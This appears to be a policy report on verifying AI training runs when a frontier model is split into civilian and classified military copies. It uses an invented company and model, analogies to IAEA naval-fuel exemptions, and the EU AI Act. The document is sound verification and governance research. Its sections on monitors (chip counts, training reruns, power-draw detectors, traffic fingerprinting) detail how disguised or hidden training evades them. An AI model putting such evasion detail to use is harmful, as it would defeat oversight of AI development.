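| Main training run | 1 March to 23 May 2027, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Government data used before the split | None |
| Commitment to the weights | Published 24 May 2027; begins 7c41e9 |
| Split point | 1 June 2027 |
| Copies for government customers | One, to the defence ministry, 1 June 2027, classified network |
| Later training, civilian version | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP up to 30 September |
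| Later training, classified version | Below the reporting amount of 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Returned from the classified side | Nothing |

The regulator learns how large the training run was, how many copies the ministry received and whether anything came back, but not what the ministry does with Tern. Larkfield may be unable to fill in the line about the classified version's later training, as Anthropic would be unable to for Claude Gov. The ministry would then have to fill in that line and take responsibility for it, so the procedure needs signatures from both the ministry and the company.

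To make the commitment, Larkfield runs the weights file through a standard program such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character fingerprint whatever the size of the file. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. If the regulator later wants to examine Tern, Larkfield computes the fingerprint again in front of an inspector, and a match shows that this is the file from May. The match does not show that the declared run produced the file, or reveal anything about the ministry's copy. Later sections deal with both problems.

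Companies often convert a model's weights to a shorter number format so that it runs faster, which changes the file but leaves the model's behaviour nearly the same. Larkfield would therefore have to publish a fingerprint for each converted file too, or an honest copy would look like a false one. If Larkfield also publishes fingerprints of the entries in its register of copies, an outsider could guess likely customers and dates, compute the fingerprint of each guess and look for a match. Larkfield can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before computing its fingerprint, and showing that number only to the regulator.

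Choosing the split point is harder because Larkfield has a reason to place it early. After the main run, companies usually train a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. If both versions of Tern go through this training and Larkfield declares the split at the end of the main run, it could describe part of the civilian model's safety training as military work. The split point should therefore be the last moment when the two versions were the same file.

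The delivery date is a poor substitute for the date the civilian and military versions separated, because specifically military work may start well before delivery. The Intercept reports that the prototypes four companies began under their 2025 Pentagon contracts later became the basis of the tools on classified networks. Larkfield could establish the date of separation by publishing fingerprints of the copies it saves during training. The regulator would treat the two versions as one until Larkfield showed that they had separated.

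Government copies also differ from one another. Vincent notes that Pentagon systems vary in supplier, delivery method and security level. A copy on an unclassified platform such as GenAI.mil may deserve some protection, but its owner cannot claim that the whole copy is secret. If the register listed each network separately, the rules for the most secret copy would not have to apply to all the others.

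### Nuclear fuel for submarines

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear material to check. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear material, so these countries may build nuclear-powered submarines. When governments negotiated the standard inspection agreement in the early 1970s, they had to decide how inspectors should treat the submarines' fuel. According to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, the negotiating committee worked from a note by the IAEA's director general that already provided for leaving such material out of inspection. The result was paragraph 14 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

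A state that wants to use paragraph 14 must tell the agency about the activity. The state must make clear that the activity does not break any promise to keep the material peaceful, and that it will not make weapons from the material while normal inspection is suspended. The two sides then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which normal inspection stops. During that time the agency must still know the "total quantity and composition of such unsafeguarded nuclear material in the State", along with any exports. Inspection starts again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

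Paragraph 14 also limits the agency's agreement to timing, procedures and reporting. In the IAEA's wording, that agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency may therefore know how much fuel has left civilian use and when it should come back, but it has no right to learn how the submarine works or where it goes.

Larkfield's declaration follows the same division. The number of copies corresponds to the quantity of fuel, and the last line of the table corresponds to the duty to resume inspection. Another part of the standard agreement would be worth copying. If the agency's board finds that the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, the board may report this without proof of a violation, after giving the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. An AI regulator could likewise record a blank line in the declaration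 as "not verified" without having to show that the ministry was hiding something.

The comparison with submarine fuel does not hold for copying. Fuel moved to a submarine leaves the civilian store, so the agency can measure what remains and compare it with the records. When Larkfield copies Tern, the original stays in place, so an unrecorded second copy leaves no shortfall to measure. The register of copies therefore depends on file-transfer logs, staff testimony and the ministry's honesty, all weaker evidence than a weighed stock of uranium.

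### Where the submarine arrangements stand

No country has completed a paragraph 14 arrangement in the more than fifty years since governments agreed the text, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* confirmed in November 2026. Australia and Brazil are still negotiating with the IAEA, which publishes an annual report on each. Australia is acquiring its submarines with British and American help under the 2021 AUKUS pact, while Brazil is developing its own.

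South Korea is the third case. It notified the agency in September 2026 and held a first technical meeting on 8 October. The talks will run throughout 2027. It plans to launch its first submarine in the mid-2030s, using uranium enriched to no more than 20%, whereas weapons typically use more than 90%. A South Korean official said the main difficulty is letting the agency verify that no material is diverted while protecting military secrets. AI inspectors would have the same difficulty, and the nuclear negotiators have not yet shown that they can resolve it.

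Critics make three main objections to paragraph 14. The most basic is that it opens a gap in inspection. Rauf (2025), a former IAEA official, calls it a loophole in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* and points out that some submarines use weapon-grade uranium. The second is that while normal inspection is suspended, the IAEA loses continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where material has been. The third is that exempting some states creates a two-tier system, as Rauf also thinks.

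Replying for the three AUKUS partners, Britain argued in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) that the treaty's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion, and that Australia's arrangement would let the agency keep meeting its technical objectives. The drafting history supports the legal argument, but nobody can assess the technical one until the partners and the agency agree on the arrangement's terms.

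States also disagree about who should decide how inspectors treat submarine fuel. China wants the IAEA's board and all member states to settle the matter, and its ambassador applied this position to South Korea on 18 November, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The United States holds that the IAEA may negotiate directly with the state concerned. Britain adds that such talks should be confidential and accuses China of politicising the issue. China has a strategic interest in opposing submarines that American allies would operate near its waters, but other states also have reason to care about the terms because they depend on the same inspections. The AUKUS partners say that a finished arrangement will go to the board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the board could reject it.

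The third objection is about precedent, and Iran is now an example. The Iranian government says it needs its enriched uranium, including its stock at 60%, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). The IAEA estimated that stock at about 440 kilograms before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, and has had no access to the enrichment sites since. The claim does not free Iran from inspection, because paragraph 14 requires an arrangement with the agency first. But it shows how a state can use a lawful military purpose to justify keeping material that worries other states.

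An AI company or ministry could do something similar by describing an oversized training run as military. Under the split-point rule, everything in Tern's training before the split would stay open to inspection whatever the ministry called it. But the military label could keep inspectors away from a run that has no declared civilian descendant. The agreement would need a separate rule for such runs, for instance that a ministry must report the total computation even if it can keep the purpose secret.

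### How the EU's AI Act draws the line

The AI Act separates civilian from military AI by purpose. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If a company supplies a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies and the company must comply. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that armed forces may still use such a system and that their use stays outside the Act. If someone puts a purely military system to civilian use, the Act applies from then on, and whoever made the change is responsible for compliance.

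The exclusion covers AI systems, which in the Act's terms are the products people use. The duties for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter and apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market. If Larkfield sells Tern in the EU, it still has those duties even if it also supplies a copy to a defence ministry.

Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires Larkfield to keep. This includes the number of weights, the origin of the training data, and how much computation and time training took. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it also includes an account of how the company tested the model. The Commission can also ask for any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate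 the model itself, through the ordinary customer interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses or misleads the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can therefore ask about almost everything in the upper part of Larkfield's table. It is less clear what it can ask about the classified version. Its July 2025 guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, so Tern's documentation might have to cover Larkfield's own fine-tuning for the ministry. The ministry would answer that the fine-tuned product is exclusively military and so outside the Act. It probably has the better argument about the finished product, but the Commission would have a reasonable case for asking when the two versions separated, because it cannot otherwise tell which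 records belong to the civilian model.

The EU treaties also let a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The Pentagon could not rely on this protection, which belongs to member states. An American company selling the same base model in Europe could therefore face both a lawful demand for information from the Commission and an instruction from its own government to withhold it.

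The Act tracks what it excludes much less closely than paragraph 14 does. It has no register of military copies and requires no notice when a copy leaves civilian hands. The Commission's guidelines cover later training by other organisations, but an organisation that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Tern that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than thirty times the amount in Larkfield's declaration. The Commission chose this limit to spare small firms that adapt other companies' models, so it is a poor guide to how much unreported training a split-point agreement should allow.

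### Training that continues after the split

A government customer will almost always want some further training. The split-point rule allows this, but enough training in effect produces a new model that no inspector has examined.

On the civilian side, the inspector might notice that the public version of Tern has improved a lot without any declared training that would explain it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists tests for unexplained capability gains among 28 possible ways to check a halt on AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt, but the tests would also be useful under milder rules. A gain alone is weak evidence of undeclared training, since giving the model more computing time on each question can also produce one. The inspector would treat it as a reason to ask for the training records.

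On the classified side, the inspector cannot test the model and has only indirect signs to go on. Larkfield's own chips may have been running for weeks without any declared work, or the ministry may report a training total that has barely moved while its contract with Larkfield has doubled in value. Such signs would seldom justify more than a question to the ministry.

The reporting amount in step four determines this, and it should apply to the total of all later training, not to each run separately. Otherwise the ministry could train in many small pieces and never report anything. The IAEA's standard agreement guards against similar evasion by exempting small quantities of nuclear material only up to a ceiling for the whole country, which is one kilogram for plutonium. With Larkfield's figure, four runs of 10²³ FLOP would together pass the limit, although none would alone. The ministry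 would then report a date and a total. Above some higher agreed amount, the result would count as a new base model.

This rule misses small but important changes, such as fine-tuning that removes most refusals, which takes far less computation than any sensible reporting threshold. Stopping inspection at the split leaves this gap in place for the classified version. For the civilian version, the inspector can address it by asking Larkfield for a new commitment each time it releases a changed model, however little training went into the change.

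### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning secure facilities where AI companies could train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the models in classified use until then could read secret documents to answer questions but did not learn from them. Under the plan, an accredited data centre would hold both a copy of a company's model and the secret data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon intended to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The report relied on one defence official, and neither The Decoder nor Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* confirmed that the training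 had started.

If the Pentagon follows this plan, the split point becomes easier to find. The training would use a separate copy in a separate building, so the civilian weights would be unchanged. An inspector would see a new register entry for a copy sent to an accredited data centre, and perhaps a few employees with new clearances, but no sign of the training itself that they could examine.

Inspection should therefore stop when a copy of the model enters the facility. Larkfield would report the date the copy entered and agree that neither the copy nor anything trained from it will return to civilian use. The agreement would also have to cover the trial on satellite images. Those images are not secret, so a ministry has little reason to keep the trial from an inspector if Larkfield runs it on its ordinary machines. If Larkfield used the only copy of Tern for the trial, there is not yet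 a separate classified copy, and the images belong in the list of training data.

The register could become sensitive. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned in the same reporting that a single model used across the whole department might give staff information above their clearance. A separate version for each group of users could prevent this, but the register would then show how many groups exist and when the ministry set them up, which hints at how it organises secret work. Reporting only one total for each half-year would hide most of this and still let the regulator see whether the number of copies was growing.

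### Improvements that flow back

The split-point rule closes the classified version to inspection on the assumption that it no longer affects the civilian one. The assumption fails if the classified weights return to civilian development. For example, Larkfield might find that the ministry's version of Tern writes better software and use it as the starting point for the next public model. The inspector would see a break in the chain of commitments, because Larkfield could not show how it got from the last declared civilian file to the new one.

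Under paragraph 14, inspection resumes when the material returns to civilian use. For weights, inspection would have to include the training done on the classified side, since the returning file contains its effects. A ministry would rarely accept that, so in practice the rule works as a ban on return. The ministry should lose little from this, because weights trained on secret documents can carry traces of them, which gives it its own reasons to keep the file away from a public chatbot.

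Even if the weights never return from the classified network, a company could train its public model on the prompts that soldiers type or the answers they correct. The Pentagon has ruled this out for at least one product. Fortune (2026) reported in September that ChatGPT Mil, the military's version of ChatGPT, keeps its data inside its own environment and does not use them for training. That product handles sensitive but unclassified information, and the public has only the official description of how it works. An inspector could check a similar promise from Larkfield against the list of data sources for the civilian model. The model might also produce military phrases or formats that no listed source contains, but this would rarely be conclusive because so many military documents are public.

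Larkfield could also use a strong model on the classified side to write training material for a weaker public one. A company could abuse this method to hide a large training run by training the strong model in an exempt building, calling it military, and training the civilian model on its output. The civilian model would then perform better than expected from its declared computation. Better training methods have the same effect, so unexpectedly strong performance would not prove that a run was hidden.

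Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation a company spends generating synthetic training data towards the model's total, but not the computation used to train the model that generated the data. A split-point agreement could cover this by requiring Larkfield to name any model that produced a substantial part of the training data and to state how much computation was used to train it. If that model is classified, the ministry would have to confirm the figure.

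No similar rule would work for ideas. An engineer who discovers a better training method on the ministry's project can use it on the public model the next morning without moving anything across the boundary that an inspector could find. Such methods may need very little computation to develop. Scher cites an earlier estimate that about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight high-end chips provide. An inspection that starts with the main training run would also miss the small experiments that come before it.

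The rule could require a statement instead. Scher suggests that companies under a research ban should regularly submit declarations from five or more employees in different divisions that no forbidden work is under way. Larkfield's staff could sign a narrower version, which would say that no weights or data have come back but would not cover methods. A company would find it harder to keep five people to a false statement than one, especially if whistleblowers are protected. Leaving methods out would also be a concession to the company, which would be reluctant to send its best engineers to a ministry if it could not use what they learned there.

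## Checking a training run on chips that also do classified work

Larkfield declared that it trained Tern with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP between 1 March and 23 May 2027. To check this main training run, the regulator has to find out whether the chips did that work and whether they also did any work that Larkfield didn't declare. A statement from Larkfield's staff that no weights came back would not help with this.

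Most proposals for such a check go back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, and that companies keep enough records to show how they produced those weights. Regulators would track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a large stock in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, credit Shavit with the ideas of tracking chips and rerunning declared work. Of the eight later proposals they compared, seven include a register of where chips are, but only three include rerunning.

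Much of the scheme has not yet been built. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found plausible answers to every practical difficulty they identified, but warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature.

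### The procedure step by step

1. The regulator counts the chips. Inspectors visit the data centre, check the chips against delivery records and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought this could start immediately if inspectors had access, because it needs no new technology.
2. Larkfield commits to a record of the run. At regular intervals it saves the weights, the training program and the list of data used since the last save, and publishes a fingerprint of each.
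3. The regulator picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch between two saved sets of weights. The choice has to come after Larkfield has published the fingerprints, or the company could prepare only the segments it expected the regulator to check.
4. The regulator reruns those segments. It loads the weights from the start of a segment, trains on the same data with the same program, and compares the result with the next saved set.
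5. The regulator adds up the chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). If the declared work accounts for nearly all of them, there was little room for anything else.

The last saved weights must also match the commitment that Larkfield published on 24 May. This match links the declared run to the file on sale, which the fingerprint alone could not do.

The rerunning has to take place on machines that will not leak Tern's weights or data. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that all parties trust, which they say would be difficult to arrange between rival states. A national regulator would find this easier, because it could supervise a locked group of machines on Larkfield's own site.

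The results may also differ slightly even if Larkfield is honest, because chips round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the last digits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites work showing that a finished model gives identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. It also cites software that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2026 to make results repeatable at scale. Most of this evidence is about running models, not training them across thousands of chips. The regulator would need either very complete records or an agreed tolerance, and a wider tolerance would leave more room for a false record.

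Another unsolved problem that Baker and colleagues list is how to recognise data or programs designed to pass a partial rerun. A matching result shows that the recorded steps lead from one set of weights to the next, but the chips may also have done work that the record leaves out.

### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments is false and the regulator checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

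1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a share f of the segments is false, each check has a 1 − f chance of landing on an honest one, and the false record passes only if all n checks do. With f = 5% and n = 60, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the regulator catches the false record about 95% of the time. Catching a smaller false share takes many more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would catch a false share of 0.1% with 96% probability.

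The number of checks does not depend on the length of the run, so checking a long run takes a relatively small share of the computation used to train it. Tern's training lasted 84 days, or 2,016 one-hour segments, and rerunning 60 of them would take about 3% of the original computation. Rerunning 60 ten-minute segments would take 0.5%, but Larkfield would have to keep about 12,100 saved sets of weights. At two bytes per weight, these would take up roughly 7 petabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training.

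The formula assumes that the false segments make up a fixed share of the record. If Larkfield had swapped in different weights at a single point, only one of the 2,016 segments would be false, and 60 random checks would find it about 3% of the time. The regulator should therefore always check certain segments as well as the random ones. These should include the first, to confirm that training started from random weights and not from a model already trained in an undeclared run, and any in which the weights changed unusually much.

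The formula also assumes that a rerun always gives the right result. If 1% of honestly reported segments failed to match when rerun, 60 checks would produce at least one mismatch in about 45% of honestly reported runs. A single mismatch should therefore lead to a second rerun and a request for an explanation, not an accusation.

### Chips that inspectors may not enter

Sampling only tests the record Larkfield hands over. Suppose each of its chips can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40% of that in training. Tern's run then took 25 million chip-hours, or about 12,400 chips working for 84 days. A site with 20,000 such chips could have supplied about 40 million chip-hours in that time, so the regulator still has to account for 15 million.

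Larkfield might say that 2,600 of the remaining chips served customers and the other 5,000 did classified work. Those 5,000 could have carried out 1.45 × 10²⁵ FLOP during the same 84 days, enough to train a second model above the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. Even if the regulator reran every segment of Tern's training and found no fault, it would learn nothing about what those chips did.

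The count's accuracy also depends on how complete the list of sites is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI had located the facilities that house about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large, visible facilities, so a government could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips are much easier to track, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three make the high-speed memory they need. Tracking chips from the factory would also let the regulator add up deliveries to a classified building without going inside. The regulator would then know roughly how much classified computing the ministry could do, and the ministry would have to accept that.

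### How often the chips are really shared

The Pentagon and its suppliers have not published which chips do which work, so whether commercial training and classified work share chips can only be inferred. The available evidence suggests that they seldom do so at the same time.

Anthropic's classified models run in its partners' cleared clouds, not on its own training machines. The Pentagon's planned training on secret data would take place in an accredited data centre. Judging by The Decoder's report, earlier fine-tuning for the military did not use secret documents, so companies could have done it on their ordinary machines without exposing secrets.

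Companies also have an economic reason to keep a large training run on dedicated chips. The chips work in step, and each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*). If a few hundred of Tern's chips paused to answer an intelligence analyst's questions, the other 12,000 would sit idle.

The evidence is weaker for companies whose classified arrangements are still largely secret. Civilian and classified work are also more likely to share a building, a power supply or a maintenance team than chips, and a company could move a cluster from civilian training to classified work from one year to the next. Anyone who claims that shared chips make inspection impossible should therefore specify which machines are shared, on which dates, and why the work could not go elsewhere.

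### Keeping the two kinds of work apart

The simplest arrangement is to put classified work in another building, or at least in a separate cluster. The regulator would have full access to the civilian side, check that no data cable crossed the boundary, and count the chips on both sides if the ministry agreed. This would reveal the location and perhaps the size of the classified cluster, but not when it is busy. It would also cost money, because Larkfield could not lend idle classified chips to Tern.

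Agreed time slots would let both kinds of work use the same chips. Larkfield would save the civilian weights, publish a fingerprint of them, hand the machines over for a fixed period, and show afterwards that training resumed from the same weights. But if all 20,000 chips were off limits for six hours a day, the regulator would be unable to monitor 10 million chip-hours over the 84 days, the same number as if 5,000 chips were permanently closed to it. The ministry would also have to be sure that no secret data remained in the machines. A schedule that changed with demand would show the regulator when military work increased, so the slots would have to stay the same whether the ministry used them or not.

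Restricting the connections between the closed chips would limit what they can do, which neither arrangement does. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the large volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to examine the network equipment but not the programs or the data, which could stay encrypted.

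For Larkfield, one group of chips working alone for all 84 days could do about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is almost exactly the threshold above which the ministry must report further training of its copy, and about a hundredth of Tern's main run. The limit on connection speed would reveal almost nothing about military operations, because it would be the same in a quiet week and during a war. It would hamper a ministry that wanted to train large models of its own. The agreed speed would also need regular review, because researchers are finding ways to train across slower connections.

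### Fingerprinting the network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes fingerprints of the data passing through and sends only these to the inspector, while the company keeps the data. The inspector can later choose fingerprints at random, and the company must then produce the matching data in a secure facility. Programs there check that the data fit the declared work without showing the data to the inspector.

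The two sides would not need to trust the same processor, which matters because neither could easily rule out a hidden flaw in a chip the other had chosen. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, would give the company a copy of everything the device sent to the inspector, so it could confirm that only fingerprints were leaving. The device also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic that could hide a message. Each side would commit to its own number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

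Cankaya and colleagues propose a design but give no detection or false-alarm rates. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre connection carries 100 gigabits per second, though they cite existing equipment that can process traffic that fast. The design also relies on guards and physical checks to ensure the site can't send data out any other way. Even then, a determined state might disguise some results as ordinary model output. In their worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days.

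The device checks what leaves the data centre, not what the chips compute. On Larkfield's civilian cables, it could make the results of an undeclared run harder to use. On a classified cable, the fingerprints would not reveal the text of any message, but their number could rise and fall with military activity. The ministry would also have to refuse every request to produce the data behind them, so the fingerprints would be useless. If the classified cable had no device, the results of a hidden run could leave through it.

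Verification also burdens the civilian side, because the company has to store everything the device fingerprints, including customers' questions, for as long as the agreement requires. That data would be a target for theft and court orders.

### Reading the power draw of a single chip

Power sensors can monitor chips without reading any data. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for recognising training from power use. Several studies have since tested the idea. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current flowing into one NVIDIA H200, a common AI chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a whole facility in their study of data-centre power.

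| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Current into one chip, in five-second recordings | Current into one chip, 23.4 hours in total | Power of a whole data centre, in five-minute stretches |
| Hardware | One H200 | One H200 | None; simulated power data |
| Work on the chips | 17 open models and 25 other programs | One small model and some non-AI programs | One large job among eight small ones |
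| Detection | 97% of recordings sorted correctly as training, inference or other work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, and all 188 hidden episodes | At least 96% of training runs |
| False alarms | Part of the 3% sorted wrongly | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | 1% of five-minute stretches |

Inference here means running a finished model to answer questions. Unlike inference, training updates the model's weights at regular intervals. Each update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power, and these dips make training easy to recognise.

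Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the chip's power cable and used labelled examples to teach a program to recognise training. They also recorded 680 attempts to disguise training, of four kinds, and tested the program on each kind after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the attempts for three kinds and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule for spotting the training update raised the fourth result to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. Gargiulo and Kulp also report that Rahman and Tajdari had earlier used the chip's own sensors and recognised 98% of the work correctly on average, but only 43% in the hardest case. Those readings come through the operator's software, which the operator could use to falsify them, so an outside probe is better evidence.

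Kimpson's monitor was trained only on the declared work and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected hidden training after a median of three seconds, but it also stayed in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs.

The monitor is unsuitable for chips that also do classified work because it would sound an alarm whenever the ministry used them. The regulator would then know almost to the second when the military was active. The ministry could prevent the alarms only by letting the regulator record the electrical pattern of the secret work in advance. A program that looks only for training, if it worked as intended, would sound an alarm when the ministry fine-tuned its model but not when the ministry only ran it. But when Kimpson tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's program on new recordings, one mistook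 all the reading of long prompts for training, and the other completely missed one hidden training run.

The inspector also has to record the declared work properly. When Kimpson recorded one kind of work on a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same work on other days. A faulty recording can also make the monitor miss training without any sign of trouble. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings over several sessions and regularly test the monitor with training they arrange themselves. Nuclear inspectors who compare a warhead with a recorded template similarly have to know first that the template came from a real warhead.

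One false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip would mean about 7,000 a day across the 2,600 chips that serve Larkfield's customers. The true rate could be very different, since the tested chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and served a model for less than half an hour. A large training run would cause alarms on hundreds of chips at once, so a regulator could look for that pattern, but neither study tested more than one chip.

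The raw recordings could disclose much more than whether the chips were training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, its weights and text that users had typed. Nobody has shown that this probe would reveal all of these, but a ministry could reasonably refuse to let the recordings leave the room. An information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, could keep the recordings there and report only whether it had found training.

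### Reading the power draw of a whole building

A meter on a building's main supply is much easier to install than thousands of probes. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. The program needed only two meter readings a second.

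At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute stretch, a building that follows the rules would produce about three false alarms a day. Combining the results over 24 hours brought false alarms down to about 0.1% of runs. Of eight tested ways a determined state might disguise training, the most effective hid up to 73% of the five-minute stretches, but the program still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

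These figures come from simulated power data. Published measurements support the training part of the simulation, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part and have not checked it against a real facility. The program detects a regular rhythm in power use, which some scientific computing and large batches of model tests could also produce. Equipment that evens out a building's power demand to help the electricity grid could hide the rhythm.

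For Larkfield, the meter would be of little use where Tern is training, because the declared run would produce the training rhythm for all 84 days. It would be more useful in a separate classified building where the ministry says it only runs finished models. The raw readings would show when the building was busiest, including any surge around a military operation, so here too an information barrier should give one answer for a long period. A positive answer would reveal that the ministry was probably training something. The split-point rule allows such training, so the regulator would still have to ask how much there was.

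An energy meter could not show whether a chip had also done hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation could fit within a given energy reading. The energy a chip uses per operation varies greatly with the number format and the data, so the same reading could reflect a few operations that use a lot of energy or many that use little. On NVIDIA A100 chips, the hidden work could in the worst case reach 1.16 times what the chip could do in the declared number format. In a direct test, they ran hidden work equal to 41% of that capacity with no increase in total energy, although those operations used the least energy possible and computed nothing useful.

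They brought the worst case down to 5.9% of capacity, but only if the inspector reran the declared work, knew how fast the chip was running, and assumed that the hidden work was of a kind they had measured. No inspector can yet check the speed reliably. A ministry would also refuse to let a regulator rerun secret work. For Larkfield's 5,000 closed chips, the regulator would therefore depend on the ministry's figure for the computation and could check only that it did not exceed what 5,000 chips can do.

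## Reporting totals in place of details

A regulator can do more with a ministry's figure for secret computing if that figure has to fit with others that the regulator can check. Aggregate reporting, in which a company gives inspectors totals or ranges instead of details of single runs or customers, relies on this. For each period the company would declare:

- the total computation of all its chips
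- the share that went into declared civilian training runs, and the share for other civilian work
- one undivided figure for national security work

The national security figure would be a single number covering both training and answering questions for all agencies. If the total and the civilian entries are true, the company cannot falsify this figure, because it is the total minus the civilian entries.

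### One quarter at Larkfield

Suppose that by 2029 the invented company Larkfield has grown to 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over a 90-day quarter they average 35% of that speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Larkfield's report for the quarter, also invented, looks like this:

| Entry | Computation (10²⁶ FLOP) |
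|---|---|
| Declared civilian training run | 1.50 |
| Other civilian work, mostly serving customers | 0.66 |
| National security work | 0.54 |
| Total | 2.70 |

An agreement requires companies to declare any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if all the national security work in the quarter had been one secret training run, it would have reached only about half the threshold. The regulator can therefore rule out a hidden run above the threshold in that quarter without learning what the ministry did.

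Over two quarters the same entry adds up to 1.08 × 10²⁶, which is enough for the hidden run. Larkfield could continue the run across quarters by saving the weights at the end of March and resuming training in April. At that pace the run would take about 167 days.

The result also depends on the 0.66 for other civilian work. The regulator can rerun parts of the declared training run, but millions of customers' conversations are much harder to check. If the regulator cannot confirm the 0.66, it cannot account for 1.20 × 10²⁶ of computation, and a hidden run could fit into a single quarter.

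The duty to report should fall on whoever operates the chips. Claude Gov runs in the clouds of Anthropic's partners, so a total for Anthropic's own chips would have missed it. A ministry with several suppliers could also spread one run among them. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that developers will be able to train a large model across distant data centres with little loss. If two companies each reported 0.54, the ministry could pass the threshold in one quarter. The regulator would have to add up all the companies' figures, and the sum would be the military's total use of commercial AI computing, which is more sensitive than any single entry.

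### What an error in the total does

If the regulator has checked both civilian entries but is less sure of the total, any computation missing from the total could be secret work. The table gives the most computation that could be hidden, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, if every quarter is like the one above.

| | One quarter | Two quarters | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared total | 2.70 | 5.40 | 10.80 |
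| National security entry | 0.54 | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| The same, if the true total is 10% higher | 0.81 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| The same, if the true total is 20% higher | 1.08 | 2.16 | 4.32 |

Over one quarter, the regulator can tolerate an error of up to about 17%. Over a year, a 10% error would by itself exceed the threshold, so Larkfield could hide a run even if it did no national security work.

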